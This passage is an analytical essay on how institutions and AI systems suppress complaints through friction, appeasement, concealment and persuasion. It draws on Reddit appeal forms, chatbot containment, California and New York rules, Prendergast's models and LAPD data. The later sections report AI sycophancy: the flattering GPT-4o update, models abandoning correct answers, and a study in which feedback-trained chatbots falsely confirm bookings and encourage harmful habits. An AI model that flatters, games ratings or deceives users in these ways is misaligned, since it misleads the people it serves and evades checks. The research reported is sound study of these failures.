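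Besides affecting who appealed, the form gave moderators a summary of the user's answers. One moderator told the researchers that a user saying they were willing to follow the guidelines could be enough to lift a ban. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw from the group given this form, compared with 60% from the other group. Some users may have succeeded because the form helped them explain themselves, which could have hidden the loss of others who gave up. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group whose form took just as long but whose answers the moderators never saw.

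A bigger problem is that nobody independently checked which bans were wrong. The moderators who ran the community also decided the appeals, and they could grant an appeal even when the ban had been correct. In interviews, moderators said they were more likely to reinstate users who apologised and less likely to reinstate those who blamed the moderators. That is a reasonable way to decide who deserves a second chance, but it can work against users who did nothing wrong.

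Moderators do ban people by mistake, and one said they might have failed to get a joke. To appeal, the person who made that joke would have to fill in a form asking which rule led to the ban and how they would behave in future. They might well find this more off-putting than a guilty user who is happy to apologise would. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, and the researchers changed the form to make people read the ban message. The 11 do not include anyone who gave up on the form for the same reason.

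The form hid most abusive appeals from moderators. The researchers' software classed 57 appeals in the AppealMod group as toxic, and only five of those users completed the form. But 259 of the 385 users whose appeals were not classed as toxic also dropped out, and they made up 83% of all dropouts. Atreja and colleagues conclude that people who abandoned the process were either toxic or insincere. However, they did not measure sincerity directly, and they acknowledge that some users may have struggled because English was not their first language.

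A five-minute form still seems a sensible trade-off for busy volunteer moderators. Moderators saw far less abuse, and afterwards they asked to use AppealMod for every ban appeal. This evidence is much weaker support for a similar form at a health insurer or a benefits agency. Someone who gives up on a Medicaid appeal may go without medicine, which is a far greater loss than a ban from r/pics that still lets them see the pictures. Atreja and colleagues expect more people to persist when more is at stake, which is plausible, but illness and poverty can also make persisting harder. Screening by effort could also become less effective if complainants get AI tools to fill in the forms.

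AppealMod also shows how friction distorts the overturn rate. Moderators reversed 11% of the bans whose appeals they saw under the ordinary process and 32% with the form. The researchers assigned users at random, so the bans in the two groups should have been about equally sound, but an outsider comparing the rates might conclude that bans in the form group were wrong about three times as often.

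### Chatbots and containment

Companies increasingly put a chatbot or automated phone system between their customers and their staff. Many measure how often it keeps a customer from reaching an employee, which the industry calls containment or deflection. They have good reason to want a high rate, since a customer who only needs a delivery date gets a quick answer and the company saves the cost of a call.

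A customer who gives up also counts as contained, as Brinsa, a consultancy founder, explained in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026). Suppose 1,000 people contact a company. The chatbot solves 600 of their problems and transfers 250 people to staff, and the other 150 give up. Containment is 75%, because 750 people never reached an employee. If the company then hides the option to ask for a person, and 100 of the 250 give up as a result, containment rises to 85%, even though the chatbot still solves only 600 problems.

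People may not take long to give up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. The poll relied on people's predictions of their own behavior, and it came from Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents. But if the answers are even roughly right, a chatbot could improve its containment just by taking longer than three minutes to help, because many customers would give up first.

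A member of the public described something like this in a comment to New York City officials, which Brinsa quotes. The commenter needed to return a missed call from a pharmacy and spent more than four minutes yelling at its AI phone system just to leave a message. They did not want to speak to a person and said a voicemail inbox would do. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the only choices were to go to the pharmacy or give up on the prescription.

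Contracts between companies and chatbot suppliers can strengthen or weaken the incentive to make complaints harder to file. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reported that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so clients don't pay when the chatbot fails and their staff take over. Whether this helps customers who leave in frustration depends on whether Zendesk bills for their conversations as successes.

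### Rules on reaching a person

California has passed a law, AB 1609, that applies from January 1, 2027 to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), forbids these businesses from presenting a chatbot as human and requires them to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours.

After a customer asks, the company must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but customers get no new right to sue.

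The legislature softened the bill in later versions. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) tracks the changes. An early version set the limit at five minutes and required companies to keep a process for complaints from customers who could not reach a person. Lawmakers later removed the complaint requirement, although it could have helped prosecutors find violations.

Enforcement may therefore be difficult. A company meets the good faith standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the time limits and objected in May that it was unclear how the attorney general could measure or audit good faith. Businesses had their own reasons to raise this problem, but it affects customers too.

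In June, CalChamber sent another letter asking lawmakers to let businesses keep using automated help before passing a customer to a person. The law allows this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) explained that the bill does not prohibit customer-service chatbots, even though "everybody hates them."

AB 1609 should remove some friction, but the 15-minute limit starts only when a customer asks for a person, so it does not help someone who gives up before asking. The law also does not require that the employee who answers have the power to approve a refund or correct a mistake. It covers only private businesses, so it would not apply to a state benefits agency like the one Noon dealt with, and it exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing.

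On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published draft rules against what it calls "doom loops". According to Brinsa, companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. The rules would also make it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong answers or send them through menus that do not address their problem.

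The city would presume that a company is breaking the rules if it uses an automated system and offers no way to reach a person, and the company would have to show otherwise. It could comply by offering a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. When staff are unavailable or the queue is unreasonably long, it could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback. The rules would cover old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI.

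The New York proposal addresses the problem with containment more directly, because it covers what happens to people while they are still stuck in an automated system. But it is also vaguer. Anyone with a phone log can check whether a caller waited 15 minutes, while the city would have to argue over how many useless menus are unreasonable. The rules were still a proposal as of early November.

### Designed and learned friction

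In the cases above, people chose the obstacles. Chinese officials decided to intercept petitioners. Atreja and colleagues wrote the AppealMod form and expected it to deter some users. A company's managers decide how many menus come before a human agent, even if they are thinking about costs rather than complaints. AppealMod provides the best measurement of how well deliberate obstacles can deter people. Its form took most people under five minutes to complete, yet it stopped 70% of appeals.

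An AI system could also learn to make complaints harder to file even if nobody designed it to. For example, a company might train a chatbot with a reward of 1 whenever a conversation ends without a transfer to staff, and 0 otherwise. The chatbot would earn the reward by solving the customer's problem, but also by asking for the order number a third time if the customer then gives up. Training would make both kinds of reply more common, and the second might be easier to learn for problems that the chatbot can't fix.

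The evidence from China, Reddit and customer service shows obstacles that people designed. It does not show that a trained system has learned to wear people down, although the clear incentive in the chatbot example makes this a reasonable worry. In a case between the two, a company might test 20 versions of a phone menu and keep the one that leads to the fewest calls to staff. People wrote each menu, but the one the company keeps could be exhausting without anyone having intended that.

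Learned friction can be harder to detect than friction someone designed. Users can read AppealMod's questions and object to them, and a regulator can ask a company why it removed a phone number. Learned friction might consist of thousands of slightly unhelpful replies, each looking like an ordinary mistake. To detect it, a company could take customers whose refund claims it already knows are valid and randomly assign them to the version of the chatbot from before or after the containment training. If more of them gave up with the newer version, the training would have taught it to discourage customers with valid claims.

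## Giving way to likely complainants and avoiding decisions they would contest

Friction, such as long forms and hidden phone numbers, stops people who already want to complain. An organisation can also keep people from wanting to complain by considering who would object when it makes decisions. The people who benefit from this have no reason to report it.

### Three ways to pre-empt a complaint

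Appeasement means giving likely complainants what they want whether or not it is right. A teacher appeases parents if she raises a student's grade because they tend to complain. An insurer appeases a claimant if it reverses a correct refusal just to keep the case away from an outside reviewer.

Avoidance means not making a decision someone might contest. A police officer who drives past a suspected drug deal makes no arrest, so nobody can complain about a wrongful one. A benefits office could leave a difficult application pending for months if its rules allow appeals only against a refusal.

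Error-shifting means moving errors from people who complain to people who rarely do. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year. Half of them have an adviser, and 40% of that half complain, compared with only 5% of the rest. The agency receives 450 complaints, 400 of them from people with an adviser.

The agency then retrains its software, which now checks applications from advisers more thoroughly and the rest less thoroughly. Wrongful refusals fall to 500 among people with advisers and rise to 1,500 among people without. People with advisers now make 200 complaints and people without make 75. The total of 275 is 39% lower than before, but the agency still wrongly refuses 2,000 people.

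Complaints could fall while the total number of errors rose. Each wrongful refusal of a person with an adviser leads to as many complaints as eight wrongful refusals of people without one, so the agency would receive fewer complaints even if every error it fixed in the first group caused seven new ones in the second.

In the complaint formula, error-shifting lowers the average of n·b·f across wronged people (here from 22.5% to under 14%), although each person is as likely to complain as before. A system that learns from complaints can shift errors without anyone intending it, as long as it has some information that predicts who complains, such as past appeals or fluent English. The next section describes an experiment in which language models learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of users.

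### Why an official gives in

Marie Noon appealed because Michigan had wrongly refused her, but someone the state had wrongly approved would have been very unlikely to object. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) builds an economic model on this difference.

In the model, an official decides whether each applicant gets a benefit. Half of the applicants qualify. The official looks into each case and forms a view, which is right with probability q. Applicants know whether they qualify, but they want the benefit either way.

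A supervisor can spend resources to investigate a decision. If the investigation succeeds and shows that the decision was wrong, the error is corrected and the official is penalized. The supervisor chooses in advance how often to investigate each kind of case.

Complaining takes a little effort, and people whom the official rightly refused don't bother because an investigation would only confirm the refusal. People who got the benefit don't complain either, whether or not they deserved it. So only people who were wrongly refused complain.

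Now suppose the official believes that an applicant should not get the benefit. An honest refusal will turn out wrong with probability 1 − q. The applicant then complains, and the supervisor investigates with probability r(refused, complaint). If the official grants the benefit anyway, the grant is wrong with probability q, but nobody complains. The only danger is that the supervisor happens to check it, which has probability r(granted, no complaint). The official will refuse honestly only if that is the safer choice:

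(1 − q)·r(refused, complaint) ≤ q·r(granted, no complaint)

The size of the penalty would appear on both sides, so it cancels out. Whether an official gives in therefore depends only on the pattern of investigations, and harsher punishment cannot prevent it.

If the supervisor investigates only complaints, the right-hand side is zero, and an official who is less than certain does best to grant every request. Suppose instead that officials are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8) and the supervisor investigates 90% of complaints. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the supervisor must also investigate at least 0.18 / 0.8 = 22.5% of the grants that nobody complained about.

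The required checks on grants are expensive for what they find. Out of 1,000 applicants, an honest official grants 500 and refuses 500, with 100 errors in each group. The supervisor investigates 90 complaints and finds 90 errors. The checks on grants add about 113 investigations and find only about 23 more errors. A supervisor under pressure to save money would probably cut these checks first, and officials would then have a reason to grant requests they think they should refuse.

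Officials who are less sure of themselves are more tempted to give way to likely complainants. To keep them honest, the supervisor has to investigate 60% of uncontested grants if they are right only 60% of the time, but just under 5% if they are right 95% of the time.

### How supervisors respond

The supervisor can meet the condition for honesty by investigating fewer complaints or checking more uncontested grants. Prendergast shows that the best policy does both when officials would otherwise give in, provided that it is worth getting them to work hard. The model predicts four distortions.

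The agency ignores some complaints even though every complaint in the model is justified. It also checks uncontested grants more often than the errors among them warrant. It takes too long over decisions because officials with more time become surer and so have less to fear from refusing. Its oversight becomes biased against applicants, since ignored complaints leave wrongful refusals standing and the extra checks overturn wrongful grants.

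The size of these distortions depends mostly on q. In Prendergast's example, the cost of investigating rises with the square of the share of cases covered. If officials were always honest, the supervisor would investigate every complaint and check a share of grants equal to the error rate among them. With q = 0.8, that means 100% of complaints and 20% of grants, which is not quite enough to keep officials honest. By Prendergast's equations, the best policy that keeps them honest investigates about 95% of complaints and 24% of grants, a fairly small change.

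With q just above 0.53, it covers only about 71% of complaints and 63% of grants. When q is below 0.53, the supervisor does better to stop trying to make officials work hard. Oddly, complaints against incompetent officials get less attention than complaints against competent ones, because incompetent officials are the most easily frightened into saying yes.

Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, argues that feedback from customers improves decisions when they want what the organisation wants. If a parcel doesn't arrive, the customer complains, and if nobody complains, the parcel has probably arrived. But feedback can do harm when the two sides want different things, and limiting people's ability to complain may then be efficient. An agency that ignores justified complaints may therefore be trying to stop its staff from giving in to complainants, though an outsider could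 easily mistake this for the discouragement described in the previous section. Prendergast does not think all bureaucratic failings can be justified this way.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It lets only the applicant complain, whereas a crime victim might well object when the police let a suspect go. Prendergast considers the model most relevant where the people who lose from a wrongful grant don't know about it or are poorly organised, as with taxpayers who fund a benefit. The model also assumes that investigators never wrongly side with a complainant. If they sometimes did, even an official certain of being right would have a reason to give in.

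The model also weights the two kinds of error equally. Prendergast notes that when a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval, it can be best to let people have what they ask for. Emergency services should come when someone calls 911, even though some callers don't need them. The same reasoning would favour approving a doubtful request for a cancer scan, so a high approval rate does not by itself show appeasement.

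### Keeping interest groups quiet

Leaver's *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behavior* applies a similar idea to officials who care about their reputations. In the model, even public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden from the public.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. When a power company's costs fall, a commission can open a review and lower the price households pay, but the company would probably object loudly. If the commission does nothing, the company is content, and most households don't know they are paying too much.

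Commissions whose members served longer terms opened more reviews when costs were falling, and household bills were lower as a result. A plausible reason is that members with longer terms worry less about criticism because they don't need reappointment so soon. Leaver reports that the data "soundly reject" the opposing theory that long terms are harmful because regulators gradually come to serve the industry they regulate. But states do not choose term lengths at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

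This is avoidance rather than appeasement, because a commission that never opens a review has made no decision for anyone to contest.

### The Los Angeles police

The most detailed evidence about avoidance comes from Los Angeles. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied two changes in how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) handled complaints from the public. The first followed the Rampart scandal, which began when crimes by officers in an anti-gang squad were discovered. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned over 100 convictions.

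Starting in 1998, the department sent every complaint to its Internal Affairs Division. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and dismissed 60 in 1998. Even a baseless complaint could hurt an officer, because officers could not be promoted or transferred while a case was open. Investigations took an average of 8.8 months in 1999.

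The number of arrests per crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. Drug arrests, which usually depend on an officer choosing to step in, fell by about 45%. Officers called staying in the car "drive and wave". In a 2003 survey, over 90% of them agreed that the threat of complaints kept officers from being proactive on the street.

In November 2002 the department, which had a huge backlog of cases, began letting commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicise the change. It had upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002, including those from within the department, but upheld only 916 in the first half of 2006. By 2006 the arrest-to-crime rate was back at its 1998 level.

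The recovery makes the study much more convincing because hardly anyone outside the department knew about the 2002 change. The fall in arrests after 1998 might have had several causes, since a police scandal can change how the public behaves as well as how officers do. Prendergast also looked at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby areas and did not change its oversight. Its arrest-to-crime rate varied by no more than 4% after 1998. Even its nine stations in the middle of LAPD territory showed little change.

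The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 40% is a raw figure for all crimes. Prendergast also compared individual LAPD and Sheriff's stations on most types of serious crime. With every station and type of crime weighted equally, the LAPD's rate fell by an average of about 26% relative to the Sheriff's over 1999 to 2002, and about half of that fall remained after 2002. When common crimes were given more weight, the fall was only 12%. These estimates include 1999, when officers had barely begun to react, so they do not contradict the larger figure.

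### Who bears the cost of fewer arrests

Not being arrested is the favourable decision for a suspect, so an officer who drives past is much like an official who grants every request. Victims could complain, but they rarely know whether the police did their job. Only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest even in normal times, so someone whose burglary goes unsolved cannot tell whether the police neglected the case or were unlucky. In early 2005 the LAPD upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, only nine of which concerned a failure to investigate properly. Prendergast attributes much of the officers' withdrawal to this imbalance between suspects and victims.

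The withdrawal may have led to more killings. Homicides in LAPD areas rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 and then fell, while those in the Sheriff's areas did not rise in those four years. Prendergast thinks the changes in oversight affected homicides, but cautions that the two areas had been on different trends beforehand, and draws no conclusion about crime as a whole. Arrest rates seem to have fallen further in mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, though that estimate is only weakly significant.

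Loosening oversight also had drawbacks. The department had tightened it because some officers were abusing people. Recorded use of force per serious crime was 35% higher in 2003–2006 than in 2001–2002, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. Consistent figures on force begin only in 2001, so the study cannot show whether force fell when oversight first became stricter.

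The department also upheld very few of the public's most serious complaints after the change. Between 2007 and 2009 it upheld 36 of 2,869 accusations of unauthorised force and none of 800 complaints of racial profiling. Some of those complaints were surely baseless, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were.

A fall in arrests can also be an improvement. In Prendergast's model of policing, excessive force makes an arrest more likely, so an officer who stops using it will make fewer arrests and society will be better off. Arrest figures alone don't show whether an officer has stopped using excessive force or stopped trying. Prendergast declines to judge whether the changes were inefficient overall, since people disagree about how to weigh the harm that police do against the crime they prevent.

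The study also suggests that the LAPD could check a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers had followed them up properly. A later section discusses such audits.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

Language models can also learn to appease users. A user who shows a chatbot a bad business plan will probably dislike hearing that it is bad, but has no obvious reason to press thumbs-down if the chatbot praises it. As with a wrongful grant, the person who receives false praise rarely complains.

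The ChatGPT update mentioned in the first section is the best-known case. It changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

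Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's reason for adding thumbs ratings to the reward: "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is reasonable, but the absence of a thumbs-down doesn't mean that nothing went wrong. OpenAI said its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In Prendergast's terms, the main reward probably provided some of the checks on answers that users liked, and the update reduced those checks.

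*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the updated model slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. If flattery raises ratings, a more flattering model will tend to look like an improvement in tests that rely on them.

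Users complained publicly that the new version was obsequious, which led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. The flattery was blatant enough for people to notice, and milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

All this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery or later regret the advice they took, but it does nothing about errors that users never discover.

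### Meta's experience with user ratings

Meta ran into related problems with the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The team trained smaller models to predict how users would react to an answer, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. It concluded that these predictors were "unsuitable for direct optimization" because a chatbot trained to raise their scores could exploit their biases.

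Users seldom gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked what they meant, but often did once they had a final answer. The predictor was therefore biased towards long answers over clarifying questions, even where asking first would have been more useful. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor learned to associate flattery with success. Nie and colleagues connect this to the flattery in ChatGPT.

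The predictors could also do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. Some kinds, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of positive and negative ratings from others.

Meta kept using ratings. For each message, it had a suitable model from a pool write several answers. The pool included larger models that Meta did not deploy. Meta then used the predicted reactions as one of the scores for choosing which answers to train the chatbot on. Nie and colleagues report that this more limited use of ratings keeps training from pushing the scores too high.

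The team had also seen training push a reward too far. Its main reward came from a model of paid annotators' preferences. On conversations from real users, this model scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above the previous one 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On internal test conversations, it scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried the new version on real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats it as a warning sign when the reward model scores a new version higher more than 65% of the time.

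This is an example of extremal Goodhart, since the score stopped tracking the goal once training had pushed the score unusually high. Meta noticed the failure because its goal was engagement, which it could measure directly. A company that wanted accurate answers would have to check their accuracy, because user behaviour often gives little evidence of it.

### Conceding to a user who is wrong

Appeasement can also happen after a complaint. When a user says an answer is wrong, agreeing is the easiest way for a chatbot to end the dispute.

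*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how often eight language models gave way to a user's objection. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. The researchers then took a different answer from another model and presented it as the user's objection. Some versions of the objection included the other model's full reasoning, while others only stated the answer.

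The researchers also showed each model both answers side by side and asked it to judge which was more accurate. The table gives averages over the eight models and covers only cases where the model's first answer was correct.

| How the model met the wrong answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Side by side with its own, as a judge | 31% |
| Formal objection, answer only | 16% |
| Formal objection with full reasoning | 45% |
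| "Are you sure?" followed by the user's answer | 43% |
| "The answer should be" followed by the user's answer | 76% |

The comparison between 45% and 31% is the most useful, because the models were given the same reasoning in both cases. Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often when the reasoning came from a user in conversation (GPT-4o mini was the exception). Some of the concessions were therefore probably not due to ignorance, since the models could often pick out the right answer when they were not replying to a user who disagreed.

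The 76% is harder to interpret. The statement that the answer "should be" C gives no reasons, so a model that answers C may simply be deferring, or it may be treating the statement as an instruction about what to output. The questions were also harder than average for these models, since the researchers used only those on which models disagreed. By late 2026 developers had replaced most of these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

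Faced with the flat statement, models gave up 93% of their wrong answers, compared with 76% of their correct ones. Nearly half of their first answers had been correct, but if someone treated these objections as appeals, the overturn rate would be about 85%, which could make the first answers look much worse than they were.

### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) found signs that people prefer a chatbot that gives way over one that stands its ground, so their ratings may not correct this behaviour. The researchers used written instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Of two sycophantic personas, they told one to be mildly agreeable and the other strongly agreeable. The baseline had no special instructions.

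They first tested each persona on a set of neutral questions and a set in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, and rated the persona on a five-point scale.

| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | User satisfaction compared with objective |
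|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns come from different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. All four personas did equally well on neutral questions, but under pressure the objective persona was far more accurate than the others. Users also found it the least satisfying and least respectful, and trusted it less than the baseline. A company that chose between these personas by user ratings would reject the most reliable one.

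The two sycophantic personas, however, did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal. Stronger flattery seems not to have raised ratings further. If that holds generally, ratings would push a model towards agreeableness up to a point, but would not necessarily favour extreme agreeableness.

Naveed and Fain caution that users may have disliked the objective persona's tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. A more tactful model might keep most of the accuracy without losing approval.

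Being pleasant also did not make the other personas more useful. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between personas. In the policy discussions, people who talked to the objective persona more often ended up less confident in their opinion (14% of discussions, against 4% for the baseline). On a contested question, that could be a sign of a good conversation, even if it lowers the chatbot's satisfaction ratings.

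### How far the comparison with officials goes

The official in Prendergast's model and a chatbot trained on ratings have a similar incentive. Both can be penalized for saying something unwelcome, but neither is likely to be penalized for a pleasing error unless somebody checks decisions that nobody complained about. If a developer trains only on negative ratings, for example, the chatbot faces almost no penalty for false praise.

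The chatbot's incentive is worse in one respect. People in Prendergast's model never complain about a correct refusal, so an official who is certain of being right can safely refuse. But users sometimes press thumbs-down on a correct answer they dislike. Suppose 10% of them do so when a chatbot rightly criticises their work. Flattery then earns a higher reward unless training catches at least 10% of false compliments and penalises each as much as a thumbs-down. This holds even if the chatbot is certain that the work is bad, so making it more knowledgeable would not remove the incentive.

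The comparison is weaker here because chatbot users often want something different from Prendergast's applicant. The applicant gains from a wrongful grant, and someone else bears the loss. A chatbot's user often loses from a false answer and says nothing only because the error is hard to see. Someone who asks for computer code will usually notice if it fails to run, and may well rate it poorly. Appeasement should therefore be a smaller problem for tasks like coding than for opinions, personal advice or feedback on an essay.

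In Prendergast's model, a complaint can trigger an investigation that establishes who was right. But a thumbs-down can enter an AI system's training reward without anyone investigating it, so an unjustified rating may count as much as a justified one.

Officials respond to the rules they expect to face. Los Angeles officers stopped making some arrests because they feared for their careers, and they gradually resumed after the department became more lenient. Training makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that earned good ratings, without the chatbot needing to fear or expect anything. This tendency remains after the ratings stop, until someone retrains or replaces the model. Replacing it can be quick. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o after three days, while the LAPD took about four years to return to its old arrest rate.

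## Hiding errors and persuading people not to object

An organisation can appease people by changing its decisions to suit them. It can also leave a wrong decision in place and change what the affected person knows or believes about it.

Concealment means keeping a person from ever learning of an error. Suppose a pension office underpays a widow by $12 a week and sends her statements that show only the total. She has no reason to complain, because nothing looks wrong. Persuasion means getting someone who knows the outcome to accept it. If the widow asks why she gets less than her neighbour, the office might convince her that the amount is correct.

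In the complaint formula, hiding an error lowers n, the chance that the wronged person notices it. Persuasion also lowers n if it stops the person from suspecting an error. If they have already noticed the error, persuasion lowers b, the chance that they think it worth contesting.

Events often expose a concealed error, as when a traveller reaches the airport and finds that no booking exists. Someone who has accepted a bad explanation may never learn that it was wrong. But an explanation leaves a message that an investigator can later compare with the facts, whereas concealment may consist only of a missing line on a statement.

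### When it is fair to talk someone out of an appeal

Imagine that an agency refuses the same benefit to Ana and Ben, who are both disabled. Applicants must have savings below $10,000 and a monthly income below $1,500, and the agency is supposed to count only half of a disabled person's earnings.

Ana has $14,000 in savings. When she starts an appeal, the agency's chatbot shows her the savings limit and the bank statement she sent in, and she drops the appeal.

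Ben earns $2,400 a month. Only half of that, $1,200, should count, so he qualifies. The chatbot tells him that all his earnings count and that he is $900 over the limit. This is false, but the arithmetic looks right and Ben has never heard of the rule that only half counts, so he drops his appeal too.

Ana withdraws an unjustified complaint and Ben withdraws a justified one, but each withdrawal lowers the number of complaints by one. A chatbot trained to reduce that number would earn the same reward for both conversations.

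Banning persuasion would be a mistake because it would also rule out the explanation that saved Ana a pointless appeal. Requiring explanations to be true would help Ben, but not enough. The chatbot could have told him only that the limit is $1,500 and that his payslips show $2,400. Both statements are true, and he would probably have given up anyway.

A better test is whether the person would still drop the appeal after going through the full record with an independent adviser. Ana would still drop hers, since the adviser would find the same $14,000. Ben would continue with his, because the adviser would know the rule or look it up. The test works whether the agency misled him with a lie, a selective truth or a reassuring tone. It can also cover concealment if we check whether someone who never complained would still leave the decision alone after seeing the record.

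But the record itself may be wrong. Michigan's eligibility system had not recorded Marie Noon's disability, so an adviser who read only the state's file might have agreed with the refusal. A full record therefore has to include the rules and whatever the claimant can add.

A lie can also pass the test. If the chatbot had falsely told Ana that she lived in the wrong county, she would still have dropped her appeal once an adviser pointed out her savings. The lie would not have made her give up a good appeal, but an agency still shouldn't tell it. It makes sense to require both that the explanation is true and that the person would stand by their choice.

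Some people with a good case would give up even with an adviser. Ben, for example, might be too ill to face four months of paperwork. He would then have been stopped by friction rather than a false belief, so the explanation rightly passes the test. An agency could therefore pass the test in nearly every case and still leave many errors uncorrected.

Nobody can observe what a particular person would have done with a different adviser, but an agency could make an estimate for a group. It could choose 200 withdrawn appeals at random, pay an adviser to go through each record with the claimant, and count how many people reopen their appeals. The result would depend partly on the adviser, since a combative one would lead more people to reopen than a cautious one, and honest advisers would disagree about close cases. Still, if 80 of the 200 people reopened their appeals, the agency would have good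 reason to look at what its chatbot had been telling them.

### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a chatbot can learn from ratings to conceal things and to persuade people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test situations.

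In each round of training, the chatbot talked with users simulated by a second language model, which also scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only these two labels, to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising. The reward did not depend on whether a reply was true or good for the user.

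The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer the user away |
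| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The good time the user had after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In a therapy conversation, the trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan", and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

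The booking assistant is the closest of the four to an organisation handling complaints. One simulated user wanted three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary. The chatbot searched for them with a booking tool, which returned a database error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it.

The chatbot learned three ways to handle a failed booking. It told some users that the booking had gone through, which is concealment. It tried to talk others out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This persuasion fails the adviser test, because someone who learned that a database had crashed would probably try again later. In other conversations the chatbot acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more information, which is closer to friction.

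A false confirmation earns a good rating only because the user rates the chatbot before the trip. From the airport, the same user would rate it much lower. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight to reduce this kind of problem. But hindsight would help less with the person who stayed at home, who might remember the chatbot's advice about the weather as sensible.

### Targeting the 2%

In the first version of therapy talk, every user rewarded encouragement of their bad habits. Real users vary, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, much as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Some profiles implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while others described people who made their own decisions. Only users in the first group gave good ratings for harmful encouragement.

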